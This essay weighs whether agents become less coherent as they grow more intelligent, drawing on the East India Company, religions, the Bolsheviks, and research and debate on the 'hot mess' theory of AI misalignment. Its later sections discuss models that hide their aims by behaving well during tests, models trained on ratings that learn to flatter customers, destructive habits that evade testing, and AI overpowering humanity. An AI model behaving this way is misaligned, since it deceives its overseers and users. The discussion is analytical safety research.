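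By 1680 the Company had given up trading between Asian ports and left that business to individuals. Officers could carry their own goods on its ships, but the directors still wanted the ships home on time. Captains could make more money by staying in Asia, and some deliberately delayed until the weather prevented a return round the Cape that year. The Company leased its ships and had to pay for late returns. These charges may have reached 36 per cent of its profits in a season.

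Despite these costs, Erikson's *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014) argues that private trade was central to the Company's commercial success. Captains looking for a profit tried new ports and connected markets that had little contact with one another. The *Princess Amelia*, which sailed in the early 1720s, called at ports in Arabia, India, Java, Borneo and China. Crews exchanged news in harbour, where ships stayed three or four months on average. Ruef's *Review of Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2015) notes Erikson's estimate that captains chose nearly half their ports using information from other crews, and less than a fifth because of formal orders.

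The Dutch East India Company started with about ten times as much capital as the English company and exercised tighter control. It kept trade within Asia for itself and ran it from Batavia, now Jakarta. Erikson and Bearman argue that officials there concentrated on protecting existing income and missed new opportunities, including direct trade with China. In the 1720s the English company's imports from Asia overtook the Dutch company's in value. The Dutch company later copied the English one by opening trade within Asia to its employees.

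Erikson may have counted some obedient captains as following their friends. Ruef points out that the Company's orders often let a captain choose among the ports of a whole region, but Erikson treated such orders as naming only the largest English trading post there. She also had no comparable records of Dutch routes, so she couldn't check whether Dutch captains behaved differently. Even if she is right, Erikson and Bearman compare the captains to spiders spinning webs between trees, with the Company's official routes as the trees, and private trade would not have worked without the Company.

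The directors don't seem to have planned any of this. They kept writing to captains to demand "quick despatch", and Ruef thinks the Company profited from its weakness rather than its foresight. The Company was lucky that its captains' interests overlapped with its own, since a captain who found a good new port made money for himself and added to the Company's knowledge.

Private trade also helped turn the Company into a government, with worse results for its shareholders. Erikson and Bearman describe the usual account, in which English traders living in India tried to avoid local taxes and drew the Company into political disputes it could not leave. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, helped by a conspiracy among his own commanders. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which could pay for more soldiers. Some of its employees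 made fortunes, but the Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772. Parliament declared in 1784 that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes, but the Company's governors continued to conquer territory.

Private trade therefore helped the Company to find markets and gain territory, but made it harder for the directors to control costs or keep out of wars. The conquests are evidence that an agent with poor internal coordination can defeat opponents who organise against it. But Indian states were divided too. They often fought one another, and the Company recruited most of its soldiers and borrowed much of its money in India. The Company only needed to be better coordinated than its rivals, even if its own coordination was poor.

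### Which kinds of coherence do organisations add?

Organisations most clearly improve on their members in persistence. Erikson and Bearman cite death rates among the Company's sailors of 15 to 20 per cent per sailing season. Even at the lower rate, only about 20 of 100 men would survive ten seasons, but the Company replaced those who died and kept trading for more than two centuries.

Rules also make organisations more consistent across situations, since every branch of a bank can use the same test for granting a loan. Consistency isn't always an advantage. The Soviet crews in Cuba built the same launch sites they would have built at home, which gave them away.

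Organisations coordinate their members better than the members would on their own, but they are less coordinated than a single person, because members can act in their own interests. There is little sign that organisations make more consistent choices than their members do. Discussion helps people solve puzzles, but majority voting can produce cyclic preferences even when each voter's preferences are consistent (the voting paradox). Organisations also tend to deal with goals one at a time, which creates inconsistencies that members don't have individually.

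### Corporations and AI systems

Grace points out that most of the usual argument for AI danger also applies to corporations. She adds that people don't assume corporations are coherent, and that humans and other organised groups can still control the problems corporations cause. If she is right, society might also learn to live with a powerful but loosely coherent AI system.

The East India Company was a powerful and loosely coherent agent, but society was slow to contain it. Parliament began to regulate it seriously in 1773, ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, and took over its government of India in 1858, a century after Plassey. The people under its rule had no vote in that Parliament. During the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which may have killed millions, the Company kept collecting land tax. It is therefore misleading to say that society contained the Company, because British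 politicians had the power to restrain it but Indian farmers did not.

Modern corporations face more restraints. Their staff can resign, refuse orders or talk to a journalist. Courts can fine them, lenders can stop lending, and rivals can take their customers. Almost all corporations would also fail quickly without people to work for them and buy from them. An AI system would lack this last restraint if it could do its work without human staff. But its developers can test and retrain it, and it has no legal right to own property or sue them. Corporations show that people can control powerful, loosely coherent agents that depend on them, but they are much weaker evidence about agents that don't depend on people.

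AI systems might also avoid some of the problems that make corporations incoherent. If every member of a group holds the same consistent judgements, majority voting returns those judgements, so copies of one model that always agreed would never face the voting paradox. They also would not seek private fortunes, unless training had given them goals of their own. But copies with different information or tasks could still disagree, and Hägele and colleagues found that even one model can make different errors when it repeats the same task. A company run by such copies would still need some way to settle disagreements, but the copies might need much less supervision than the East India Company's captains did.

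## How do religions and ideologies get many people to act together?

A company can pay its staff and dismiss them, but religions and political movements mostly have to coordinate people they don't pay, who may live far apart and never meet. Like companies, they use rules and officials, but they also give strangers the same text to follow, demand sacrifices that put off half-hearted recruits, teach that a god is watching, and treat some things as beyond price. These additional methods mainly strengthen internal coordination and persistence.

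### A shared doctrine

Suppose 700 farmers want to hold a weekly market but can't consult one another. If each picks a day at random, only about 100 will turn up on any given day. If they share a religion that requires everyone to pray in town on Fridays, they can all trade then. They don't need to know why prayers are on Friday, as long as each farmer expects the others to follow the same rule.

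Islamic teaching fixes the place, the dates and the order of the rites for the pilgrimage to Mecca, and in 2019 about 2.5 million people performed them within the same few days. Saudi officials now manage the crowds, but pilgrims had been meeting in Mecca for more than a thousand years before there was a Saudi state.

A doctrine's followers don't each need to be reliable, because in a large group their separate lapses mostly even out, as they do when many farmers clear land. For example, a preacher can expect an audience even though any one follower might not come.

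### Costly requirements

A group that shares its food and housing will attract some people who don't want to work. It can discourage them by asking for a sacrifice. Suppose living in a commune is worth 10 to anyone, and the commune bans alcohol, tobacco and meat. The ban lowers that value by 4 for a believer, who half wants to give these things up anyway, but by 12 for a freeloader. The believer still gains 6 by joining, while the freeloader would lose 2 and stays away. The ban has this effect even if it has no other benefit. The anthropologist Richard Sosis discusses a theory of this kind in *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, which treats religious rituals as a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment. Sacrifices can also keep members from leaving, since someone who has given away her house has less to go back to.

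Communes are a good place to test the theory because many of them fail quickly. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, cite a study of 143 American communes founded before 1900, in which 63 per cent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, asked whether strictness might explain such a gap, using records of the restrictions and rituals that 83 American communes imposed in the 19th century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but secular ones gained no clear benefit. Sacrifice may therefore help a commune last only when members share a belief that gives it a point. But some communes may also have had more rules on record because they had lasted long enough to make them.

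Modern communes give the theory less support. Bader and his co-authors checked whether 454 communes from a 1995 directory still existed in 2000. Of the religious communes, 86 per cent had survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. Once the researchers allowed for size, age, land ownership and several other differences, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Charging a fee to join, sharing income and living in the countryside made no clear difference either. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, older or owned their land.

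Religion may still have an effect. In the final analysis, religious communes had about 48 per cent higher odds of surviving, but only 233 communes had complete records, so the estimate is very uncertain. Allowing for age could also hide part of religion's effect, if religion is one reason the older communes had lasted. And the directory left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most demanding communities.

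### Belief in being watched

Cheats are harder to catch in a city of strangers than in a village, where neighbours soon notice them. *Religion and Morality* describes the psychologist Ara Norenzayan's argument that belief in gods who see and punish wrongdoing helped solve this problem as societies grew.

*Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) tested part of this idea with 2,228 people, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage labourers. In one game, a player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. In one version, the money in one cup would go to the player and the money in the other to an unknown person of the same religion who lived far away. Before each roll, the player silently picked a cup. If the die showed one colour, the player was supposed to put a coin in that cup, and if it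 showed the other, in the other cup. An honest player would put about 15 coins in each. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but the researchers could tell whether a group of players kept more than chance would explain.

Players who rated their god highest for watching and punishing people had 26 per cent higher odds of giving each coin to the distant believer than players who rated their god lowest. A difference of that size would raise a gift of 13 coins to almost 15. In a second game, players divided ten coins as they liked, and those with the highest rating for their god gave the distant believer up to 1.25 more coins than those with the lowest. Lang and his colleagues found similar but slightly smaller effects when players divided money between a neighbour and a distant believer. Believing that the god rewarded people had no clear effect.

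These are correlations. To test for cause and effect, the researchers reminded players at some sites of their god, for instance by holding the game in a temple. These players were no more generous to distant believers than players who got no reminder. Lang and colleagues suggest that many people were already dividing the money almost equally, which left little room for a reminder to make them more generous.

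The god's moral views may not matter much. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used data from the same project, in which people listed what angered their god. Those who listed more moral offences were not reliably fairer to distant believers. Belief in a watchful god also had no consistent effect on how people treated members of other religions.

### Did watchful gods come before large societies?

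In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* that belief in watchful gods appeared after large societies did, which would mean that it didn't make them possible. UConn Today's *Big Gods Came After the Rise of Civilizations, Not Before, Study Finds* reports that they analysed 414 societies from 30 regions, using a historical database called Seshat. They concluded that gods who punish immorality tended to appear only after societies had grown to about a million people.

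Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found a serious flaw in how Whitehouse's team handled missing data. For 490 of the 801 entries in the analysis (61 per cent), the database did not record whether people believed in moralizing gods, and Whitehouse's team counted all of these as cases where people did not. Most of the gaps were for smaller societies, which often had no writing, so this made the gods look more recent than they may have been. Hawaiians, for example, probably believed in punishing spirits long before Europeans arrived and could write the belief down, but the database dated it from that arrival. When Beheim's team moved the first appearance of the gods back by a century in each region, the gods came before the main growth in social complexity.

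Whitehouse's team retracted the paper, corrected and extended the data, changed their statistical method and reached the same conclusion in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022). A reply to commentators, *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), argues that measuring the same things in other ways is unlikely to change the result much. Neither side is neutral, since Norenzayan is one of Beheim's co-authors and Whitehouse and Turchin were defending their own database.

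The answer may also depend on what counts as a moralising god. Scientific American describes a 2015 study of Austronesian societies, in which a general belief in supernatural punishment came before complex societies but "big gods" came after them. Whether moralising gods came before or after complex societies is unsettled, because the original *Nature* result was unsound and the corrected one still relies on researchers' judgments about the beliefs of people who left no writing.

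If the gods did come later, they could still have helped hold together societies that had grown for other reasons. Whitehouse's team thought rituals were one of those reasons. In Patzelt's summary of their view, in *How Complex were Ancient Societies and Religions?*, shared doctrinal rituals helped societies become more complex and gave people a common identity. That would make shared doctrine more important than fear of punishment.

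### Values that are not for sale

An employer can break a strike by offering workers, one at a time, a bonus to return. This won't work if the strikers think crossing a picket line is shameful at any price. Psychologists call such commitments sacred values, and *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* defines them as preferences, beliefs and practices that a community protects from material trade-offs. They needn't be religious, since people can hold their nation sacred too.

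Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinians for *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). Participants considered hypothetical peace deals that gave up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some saw a version that added a material benefit, and others saw one in which the enemy also gave up something it held sacred. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, whereas the enemy's sacrifice reduced them.

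Someone who feels insulted by a bribe can consistently prefer a deal without money to the same deal with money added, even though extra money would normally make a deal no worse. Sacred values also seem to make people more persistent. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* describes these values as highly stable and hard for other people to influence.

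Most of this evidence concerns what people say they would do. Sacred values also don't rule out all bargaining. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to estimate how each group valued 256 possible peace deals, and both groups preferred 55 of them to the existing situation. The most popular deals offered practical benefits such as freedom of movement, along with access to holy sites for everyone. A population can therefore be willing to compromise even if its most devoted members are not, although *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off those members could backfire.

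### The Bolsheviks from 1917 to 1921

Political movements can use many of the same methods without belief in a god. The Bolsheviks, the Russian revolutionary party led by Vladimir Lenin, had a doctrine based on Karl Marx's writings and used newspapers to tell distant branches what the leaders wanted. Their history of prison and exile had deterred casual recruits.

In his classic account of Bolshevik discipline, *The Organizational Weapon* (1952), the American sociologist Philip Selznick argued that the party turned volunteers into agents whom its leaders could send wherever they were needed. It took up most of a member's life, weakened competing loyalties and trained its members to work inside other organisations. Party members in a trade union, for example, were supposed to agree on a position beforehand and vote together. If 15 people in a meeting of 100 do this, and the other 85 vote as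 if by tossing coins, the 15 get their way about 94 per cent of the time.

Selznick relied heavily on party writings, which describe the discipline that leaders wanted. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), the historian Alexander Rabinowitch found much less of it in 1917. The party had about 24,000 members at the start of the year, by its own count, and perhaps ten times as many by the autumn. Its branches often acted on their own. In September Lenin urged an immediate uprising, and his colleagues on the Central Committee ignored him. In October the committee voted ten to two to prepare one. Lev Kamenev, who had voted against, then criticised the plan in a non-party newspaper. Lenin wanted him expelled, but he remained in the party.

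Rabinowitch thinks this looseness helped the Bolsheviks, because it kept them in touch with workers and soldiers and stopped Lenin from acting too early. The Bolsheviks took the capital within weeks of the vote. They won only about a quarter of the votes in the national election that followed, so they closed the new assembly after one sitting. By the end of 1920 they had largely won a civil war with an army of about five million, mostly peasant conscripts who had never joined the party. Their main opponents attacked from different directions and agreed on little except hatred of the Bolsheviks.

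The party itself came close to splitting over whether to make peace with Germany. When 63 leading members voted in January 1918, 15 backed Lenin's proposal to accept the German terms, 32 backed a revolutionary war, and 16 backed Leon Trotsky's plan to stop fighting without signing a treaty. The following month, with German troops advancing and Lenin threatening to resign, the Central Committee accepted harsher terms by seven votes to four, with four abstentions. All of them wanted revolution to spread across Europe, but their doctrine didn't settle whether to risk their own revolution for it.

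The Bolsheviks also reversed several of their aims. They had promised workers control of the factories, then put individual managers in charge. They had demanded all power for the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers, then moved that power to the party. In March 1921 sailors at Kronstadt, a naval base that had strongly supported the revolution, rebelled and demanded free elections to the soviets. While troops were putting down the revolt, a party congress banned organised factions and secretly gave the Central Committee the power to expel its own members. The same congress replaced the seizure of grain from peasants with a tax, which led the party back towards the private trade it had tried to abolish.

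Some recent historians think this discipline came more from holding power than from a plan the party had from the beginning. Rabinowitch argues in *The Bolsheviks in Power* (2007) that the party became authoritarian largely through its struggle to survive. In *Inside Lenin's Government* (2018), Lara Douds describes how party committees gradually took over from a cabinet that at first did much of the governing. If they are right, the Bolsheviks won power as a fairly loose party and became much stricter while trying to keep it.

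Power also weakened the old method of screening members. In 1919, when an enemy army was advancing on Moscow, Lenin welcomed new recruits because people were unlikely to join then for personal advantage. After victory, membership could bring a good job, and in 1921 the party expelled well over 100,000 people, many of them for careerism or misconduct. The ban on factions didn't end the leaders' quarrels either. In October 1917 the Central Committee had chosen seven men, including Lenin and Joseph Stalin, as a political bureau to guide the uprising. Lenin died in 1924, and Stalin later had the other five killed.

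### How a shared creed splits

People can share a creed for years without noticing that they understand it differently. The disagreement matters only when they have to act on it. In 1529 the Protestant reformers Martin Luther and Huldrych Zwingli met at Marburg, at the invitation of a German prince who hoped to build a military alliance. They agreed on 14 of 15 articles of faith and on most of the fifteenth. But Luther held that Christ's body was really present in the bread of communion, while Zwingli thought that the bread represented it. Both relied on the same sentence in the Bible, "This is my body". They couldn't agree on what it meant, and the prince didn't get his alliance.

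A schism is a failure of coordination within a group, and the methods that unite the group can make the split worse. Two departments of a company that disagree about a budget can settle on a figure in between. But Luther could not trade his view of communion for a larger share of the alliance's money, because he held that view sacred. People who have given up a great deal for a cause may also be less willing to let others redefine it.

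When a movement splits, each half may be better coordinated than the whole was. The Bolsheviks began as one side of a split among Russian socialists in 1903, at a congress that had just agreed on a common programme. The delegates fell out over who could be a member. Lenin wanted to require members to take part personally in a party organisation, while Julius Martov would also have admitted people who regularly helped one under its direction. Martov won that vote, but the party divided anyway, which let Lenin build a stricter party with the people who agreed with him.

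## Are more intelligent beings less coherent?

Humans are the most intelligent species on the planet, yet they need shared texts, sacrifices and officials to act together for long, and their movements still split. In a 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein proposed that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. If he is right, a superintelligent machine is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. He also expects its faults to be easier to spot, because an incoherent system would misbehave visibly at every stage of its development, whereas a coherent one with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal clashed with human interests.

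His general argument is that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a severe constraint, which is harder to satisfy in a more complex system. Suppose each of an animal's habits has an independent 95 per cent chance of helping it survive. The chance that all of them help is 77 per cent for an animal with five habits and about 0.6 per cent for one with 100. Perfect coherence therefore becomes much rarer as behaviour becomes more complex. But on average 95 per cent of the habits help in both animals, so the argument gives no reason to expect the typical degree of coherence to fall.

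Sohl-Dickstein also pointed to the language models of the time. When they did something unexpected, they almost never seemed to be following a clear goal of their own, and small changes in the wording of a request could change the result. But people mostly used these models to answer questions one at a time, which gave the models little opportunity to pursue a goal.

### A survey of 60 entities

To test his idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had a doctorate or were working towards one, and who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them wrote lists, one each of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. The lists came to 60 entities. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (One person both listed the organisms and ranked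 intelligence.)

Sohl-Dickstein told the first group to judge capability and ignore how well an entity used it. He put the coherence question in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous:

- how well the entity's behaviour can "be explained as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"
- how well its behaviour fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"
- to what degree it is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

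He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each of them. Nobody ranked both qualities, so no one could build a link between them into their answers.

When he averaged the rankings, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those the other group considered less coherent. This was true among living creatures, among human organisations and among machine-learning models.

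Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, since it collected the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed wildly. He thinks this disagreement can't explain such a strong trend, but says it should make people suspicious of what the question measured. He also accepts that the trend might reverse if very intelligent agents can examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. If intelligence and coherence began to rise together in AI systems, he would treat that as a warning sign.

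The way people choose examples could also have created some of the pattern. If intelligence and coherence were unrelated, a group of 100 organisations might include 25 with both, 25 with only intelligence, 25 with only coherence and 25 with neither. If those with neither failed early, nobody would have heard of them. Among the rest, half of the 50 intelligent organisations would be coherent, compared with all 25 of the unintelligent ones. Anyone who studied only the organisations they had heard of would conclude that intelligence makes organisations less coherent. This explanation works less well for animals, because success isn't the reason people know about sloths.

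### What were the raters judging?

The three versions of the coherence question are not equivalent. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a LessWrong post about later research on the same idea, argues that the first two bring to mind something that wants one specific thing. The third is about parts that work against each other.

A being with many goals can do badly on the first version without failing the third. A doctor might treat patients, coach a football team and sing in a choir. No single goal explains her week, but with a sensible timetable, none of these activities undermines the others. One utility function could give weight to all three, but an observer would struggle to work out what it was. A sea anemone does less, so its behaviour is easier to sum up, and it may seem more coherent for that reason alone.

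Sohl-Dickstein raises a similar worry himself. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of what crows do, and purposeful behaviour looks incoherent when nobody understands it.

Raters may also have pictured simple creatures only in surroundings that suit them. Army ants follow one another's scent trails, which usually works well. But if a group loses the main trail, the ants can follow each other in a circle until they die. A rater who imagined ants carrying food home would not have counted this failure, which is worse than most human self-sabotage.

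Some of the judgements probably reflect something real. Another commenter on the same post agrees that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it can do far more. The commenter distinguishes "relative coherence", how well an agent's parts fit together compared with how well they could, from "absolute coherence", the ability to make many parts work together at all. A student who skims a textbook can solve more problems than before, but her relative coherence has fallen because what she learned is poorly connected to the rest of her knowledge. An agent could therefore score lower in a survey like this one and still be better at large projects.

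Sohl-Dickstein would like to replace opinions with measurements. He suggests measuring how much of a scarce resource, such as time or food, an animal uses for things that don't directly help it survive or reproduce. For an organisation, the equivalent would be money or staff time that doesn't serve its mission. He admits it is unclear how to count play or courtship. The animal measure would also have the same problem as the survey question. Few people are more persistent than a monk who prays for six hours a day for 40 years, but he would score as highly incoherent because prayer doesn't directly help him survive or reproduce.

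### Evolution as a source of coherence

The survey's raters also judged machine-learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may be responsible, because greater intelligence lasts in a species only if individuals use it to survive and reproduce rather than to undermine themselves.

If so, humans may be a misleading guide to machines, since an AI system as intelligent as a person could be much less coherent. But Sohl-Dickstein notes that evolution doesn't always favour coherence. A peacock's tail can help him compete with other males for mates even if such tails leave the species worse off. Ranks are also hard to compare across categories. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual person, because organisations are made of people. And developers discard models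 that do nothing useful, so machines undergo selection too, though a much shorter one.

### Measuring errors instead of opinions

Sohl-Dickstein later helped test the idea on AI models. Hägele and colleagues gave models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, each task at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They then calculated each model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias.

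Their clearest finding is that this share rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more scattered. The scatter may still come from the question rather than from the long reasoning, because some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can.

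Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts. Averaging ten independent answers cuts it to about a tenth without changing the bias. But an AI agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, while on the hardest it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not on one of the two tests. The researchers also trained some very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned which point to aim for before they could reach it reliably.

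### What a high score leaves out

Suppose three models answer a question many times, and the right answer is 100.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| B | 80 or 120, equally often | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| C | 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Models B and C have the same error-incoherence, but B's total error is 400 times as large.

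A model's score can even rise while its answers become less scattered. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, which gives a score of 0.4. A larger version has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 14. Its total error has fallen from 100 to 20, but its score has risen to 0.7. Something like this happened with Qwen3 on the hardest questions, where bias and variance both shrank as the models grew, but variance shrank more slowly.

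### The dispute over the word "coherence"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that Hägele and colleagues gave a technical quantity an everyday name, then drew conclusions that depended on the everyday meaning. By their definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The critique also argues that a high score from a highly capable model is no reason for reassurance.

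One commenter compared the paper to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, in which researchers name part of a program after a human quality, study the program, and announce discoveries about the quality. Another pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a perfect player varies her moves unpredictably, so a measure that treats variation as error would score her poorly.

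The post's author also thought the paper's abstract emphasised the wrong results about model size. On four of the five groups of questions, error-incoherence fell as the Gemma 3 models got larger, and it rose slightly only on the hardest group. One commenter replied that the overall relationship was unclear, which fairly describes the results.

A more theoretical dispute concerned whether AI systems are likely to become optimisers, systems that reliably push towards one goal. Hägele and colleagues argued that almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed goal, so nobody should expect this without considerable effort. The critic replied, in a response he had Anthropic's own model Claude write, that almost none of them amount to producing grammatical English either, yet language models do so because developers train them to. The rarity of a behaviour among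 possible systems is therefore little guide to whether training will produce it.

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They wrote that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt resemble one another. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply, especially about superintelligence. Their revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and their revised blog post describes its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent".

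Hägele and colleagues kept their basic question, which is what a model's errors look like, not how often they happen. A model can fail less often while its remaining failures become more scattered. This was their answer to a commenter who had found it absurd to suggest that models were becoming less coherent when the industry measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete.

Scattered errors may still be some evidence about a model's goals. Another commenter argued that a capable model with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, like an AI agent that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin. On this view, scattered failures make a fixed wrong goal less likely. But this commenter thought the paper offered only "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems. The critic replied that a model hiding its aims would behave well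 during tests, so its few errors might be ordinary slips. Those slips would give it a high error-incoherence score however firmly it held its aims.

The tests also left out one likely source of consistent errors, a gap between the goals used to train a model and what people want. Hägele and colleagues believe the two were close on these tasks. They worry that where the two differ, the gap will account for most of the remaining error as models improve. For example, a customer-service model trained to get high ratings might learn to flatter people. A weak version would flatter some customers and confuse others, while a more capable one would flatter them all.

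## Is modest coherence enough to be dangerous?

On the sufficiency reading, the most capable AI systems could be about as incoherent as people and still be dangerous, because human incoherence did not protect other species from humans. Grace puts this view most briefly when she remarks that people are already close enough to utility maximisers to be alarming, though she says this in passing, in an essay that mostly looks for holes in the case for disaster. She also doubts that closeness to a maximiser is a single scale, since an agent could evaluate its options quite consistently and still have little tendency to make itself more coherent.

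### A human in the AI's place

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that a superintelligent machine would probably be too messy to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman consistency. One reader answered with a parody in which amoebas worry that a human who wants a factory to produce more food might kill them in vast numbers with soap and bleach. But the amoebas have noticed that they are messy and that cleverer creatures are even messier, so they conclude that humans are unlikely to pursue a harmful goal consistently.

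The amoebas could be right about all of this, and people would still kill them when cleaning a sink. A powerful agent can destroy a weaker but more coherent one, often without noticing. The reader also mentions the US Congress, which Sohl-Dickstein's raters considered one of the least coherent organisations on their list. It still passes laws that bind everyone in the country.

The parody supports the claim that an incoherent agent can do harm, but Sohl-Dickstein already accepts this, since he expects such agents to cause accidents. It doesn't support the stronger claim that an incoherent agent can wipe out its victims or rule them. Amoebas, the victims in the parody, still live in ponds, in soil and inside people, and bleach hasn't brought them close to extinction.

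*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong post about the same essay, uses Congress differently. It asks readers to imagine giving Congress, or a random person, the power to achieve almost anything. Either would probably still pursue useful intermediate goals, such as gathering resources, so an agent needs to be only somewhat coherent for instrumental convergence to apply. But this example assumes the agent already has the power, and an agent that would use great power badly may be too disorganised to acquire it.

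The post also quotes Lauro Langosco, who prefers to ask how much a system influences its surroundings rather than how coherent it is. Humans build roads and helicopters, which would almost never appear in a world where nobody was trying to make them. By that test, people have a large influence on the world, even if their everyday choices are inconsistent.

The commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* who distinguished relative from absolute coherence makes a similar point by comparing neighbours. A young civilisation of orcas would be better off living beside a nematode, a tiny worm, than beside humans, and better off beside humans than beside a machine much cleverer than humans. The worm may have the most relative coherence because its few parts fit together well, but it has too few parts to have much absolute coherence, which matters more to its neighbours. The commenter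 compares humanity beside a more capable AI to an ant colony beside a person. If the person has any opinion about what should happen to the garden, the ants' opinion will soon stop mattering.

### One persistent habit

An AI could show the odd, persistent and destructive behaviours that Amodei worries about without being coherent overall, just as a person can be disorganised in most of his life and still hold one grudge for 20 years.

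Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose training leaves a system with 500 odd habits. Each has a 4 per cent chance of being persistent and, independently, a 1 per cent chance of being seriously destructive. The chance that at least one habit is both is

1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

If the chance of persistence rose to 40 per cent, the result would be about 87 per cent. Amodei expects such a rise, because systems that complete longer tasks need more long-term coherence.

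Amodei's examples are peculiar. A model might conclude that it is inside a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players, or decide that humanity deserves to die for driving animals to extinction. Neither involves a plan to gain power as a step towards something else. Developers would try to find such habits and train them out, which the calculation doesn't account for. But Amodei warns that a habit might not appear during testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

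Amodei still lists coherence as an ingredient of the danger, alongside intelligence, agency and poor controllability. Unlike the older case, he expects to find it in part of a system's behaviour rather than all of it. If that part is dangerous, inconsistency in the rest is no protection.

### Capability times coherence

In Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula, an agent's effectiveness is its capability times the share of that capability it applies coherently. An agent can therefore become more effective while becoming less coherent, as long as its capability grows by a larger factor than its coherent share shrinks. Each agent in the table has ten times the capability of the one before but only a third of its coherent share. The second agent would be less effective than the first only if its coherent share fell below 6 per cent.

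| Capability | Coherent share | Effectiveness | Capability left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 6.7% | 667 | 9,333 |

Nobody knows how fast the share falls, or whether it falls at all. Another commenter on the "Hot Mess" post hypothesizes that small gains in intelligence might make up for large losses of coherence, but gives no evidence.

Some of the leftover capability may work against the goal, which the formula leaves out. If the second agent applies 20 per cent of its capability towards a goal and 15 per cent against it, the net effect is 1,000 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 50, which is less than the first agent's 60. Similarly, a government that subsidises fishing boats with one budget and pays owners to scrap them with another can spend heavily and leave the fleet the same size.

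Leftover capability can also hurt bystanders. In the table it grows from 40 to 9,333, much faster than effectiveness. The shipyards still pollute the harbour even if the fishing fleet stays the same size. An agent can therefore become more dangerous to those around it even as it becomes less of a threat to its rivals.

Multiplication is also the wrong model for tasks that one mistake can ruin, like the chess player's 40 moves. Extra capability makes up for occasional mistakes only if the agent can notice a failed step and retry it.

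Measuring capability and coherence separately is harder still. If researchers judge a model's capability by the tasks it completes, their figure already reflects losses from incoherence, and multiplying it by the coherent share would count those losses twice. This weakens the hot-mess reading more than the sufficiency reading. Forecasts of AI capabilities usually extrapolate from past results on such tasks, so they may already include the effects of incoherence. Developers also select for the product of capability and coherence, because customers have little use for a capable model that can't apply its abilities. Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers should settle this by measuring effectiveness directly.

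### Cortés in Mexico

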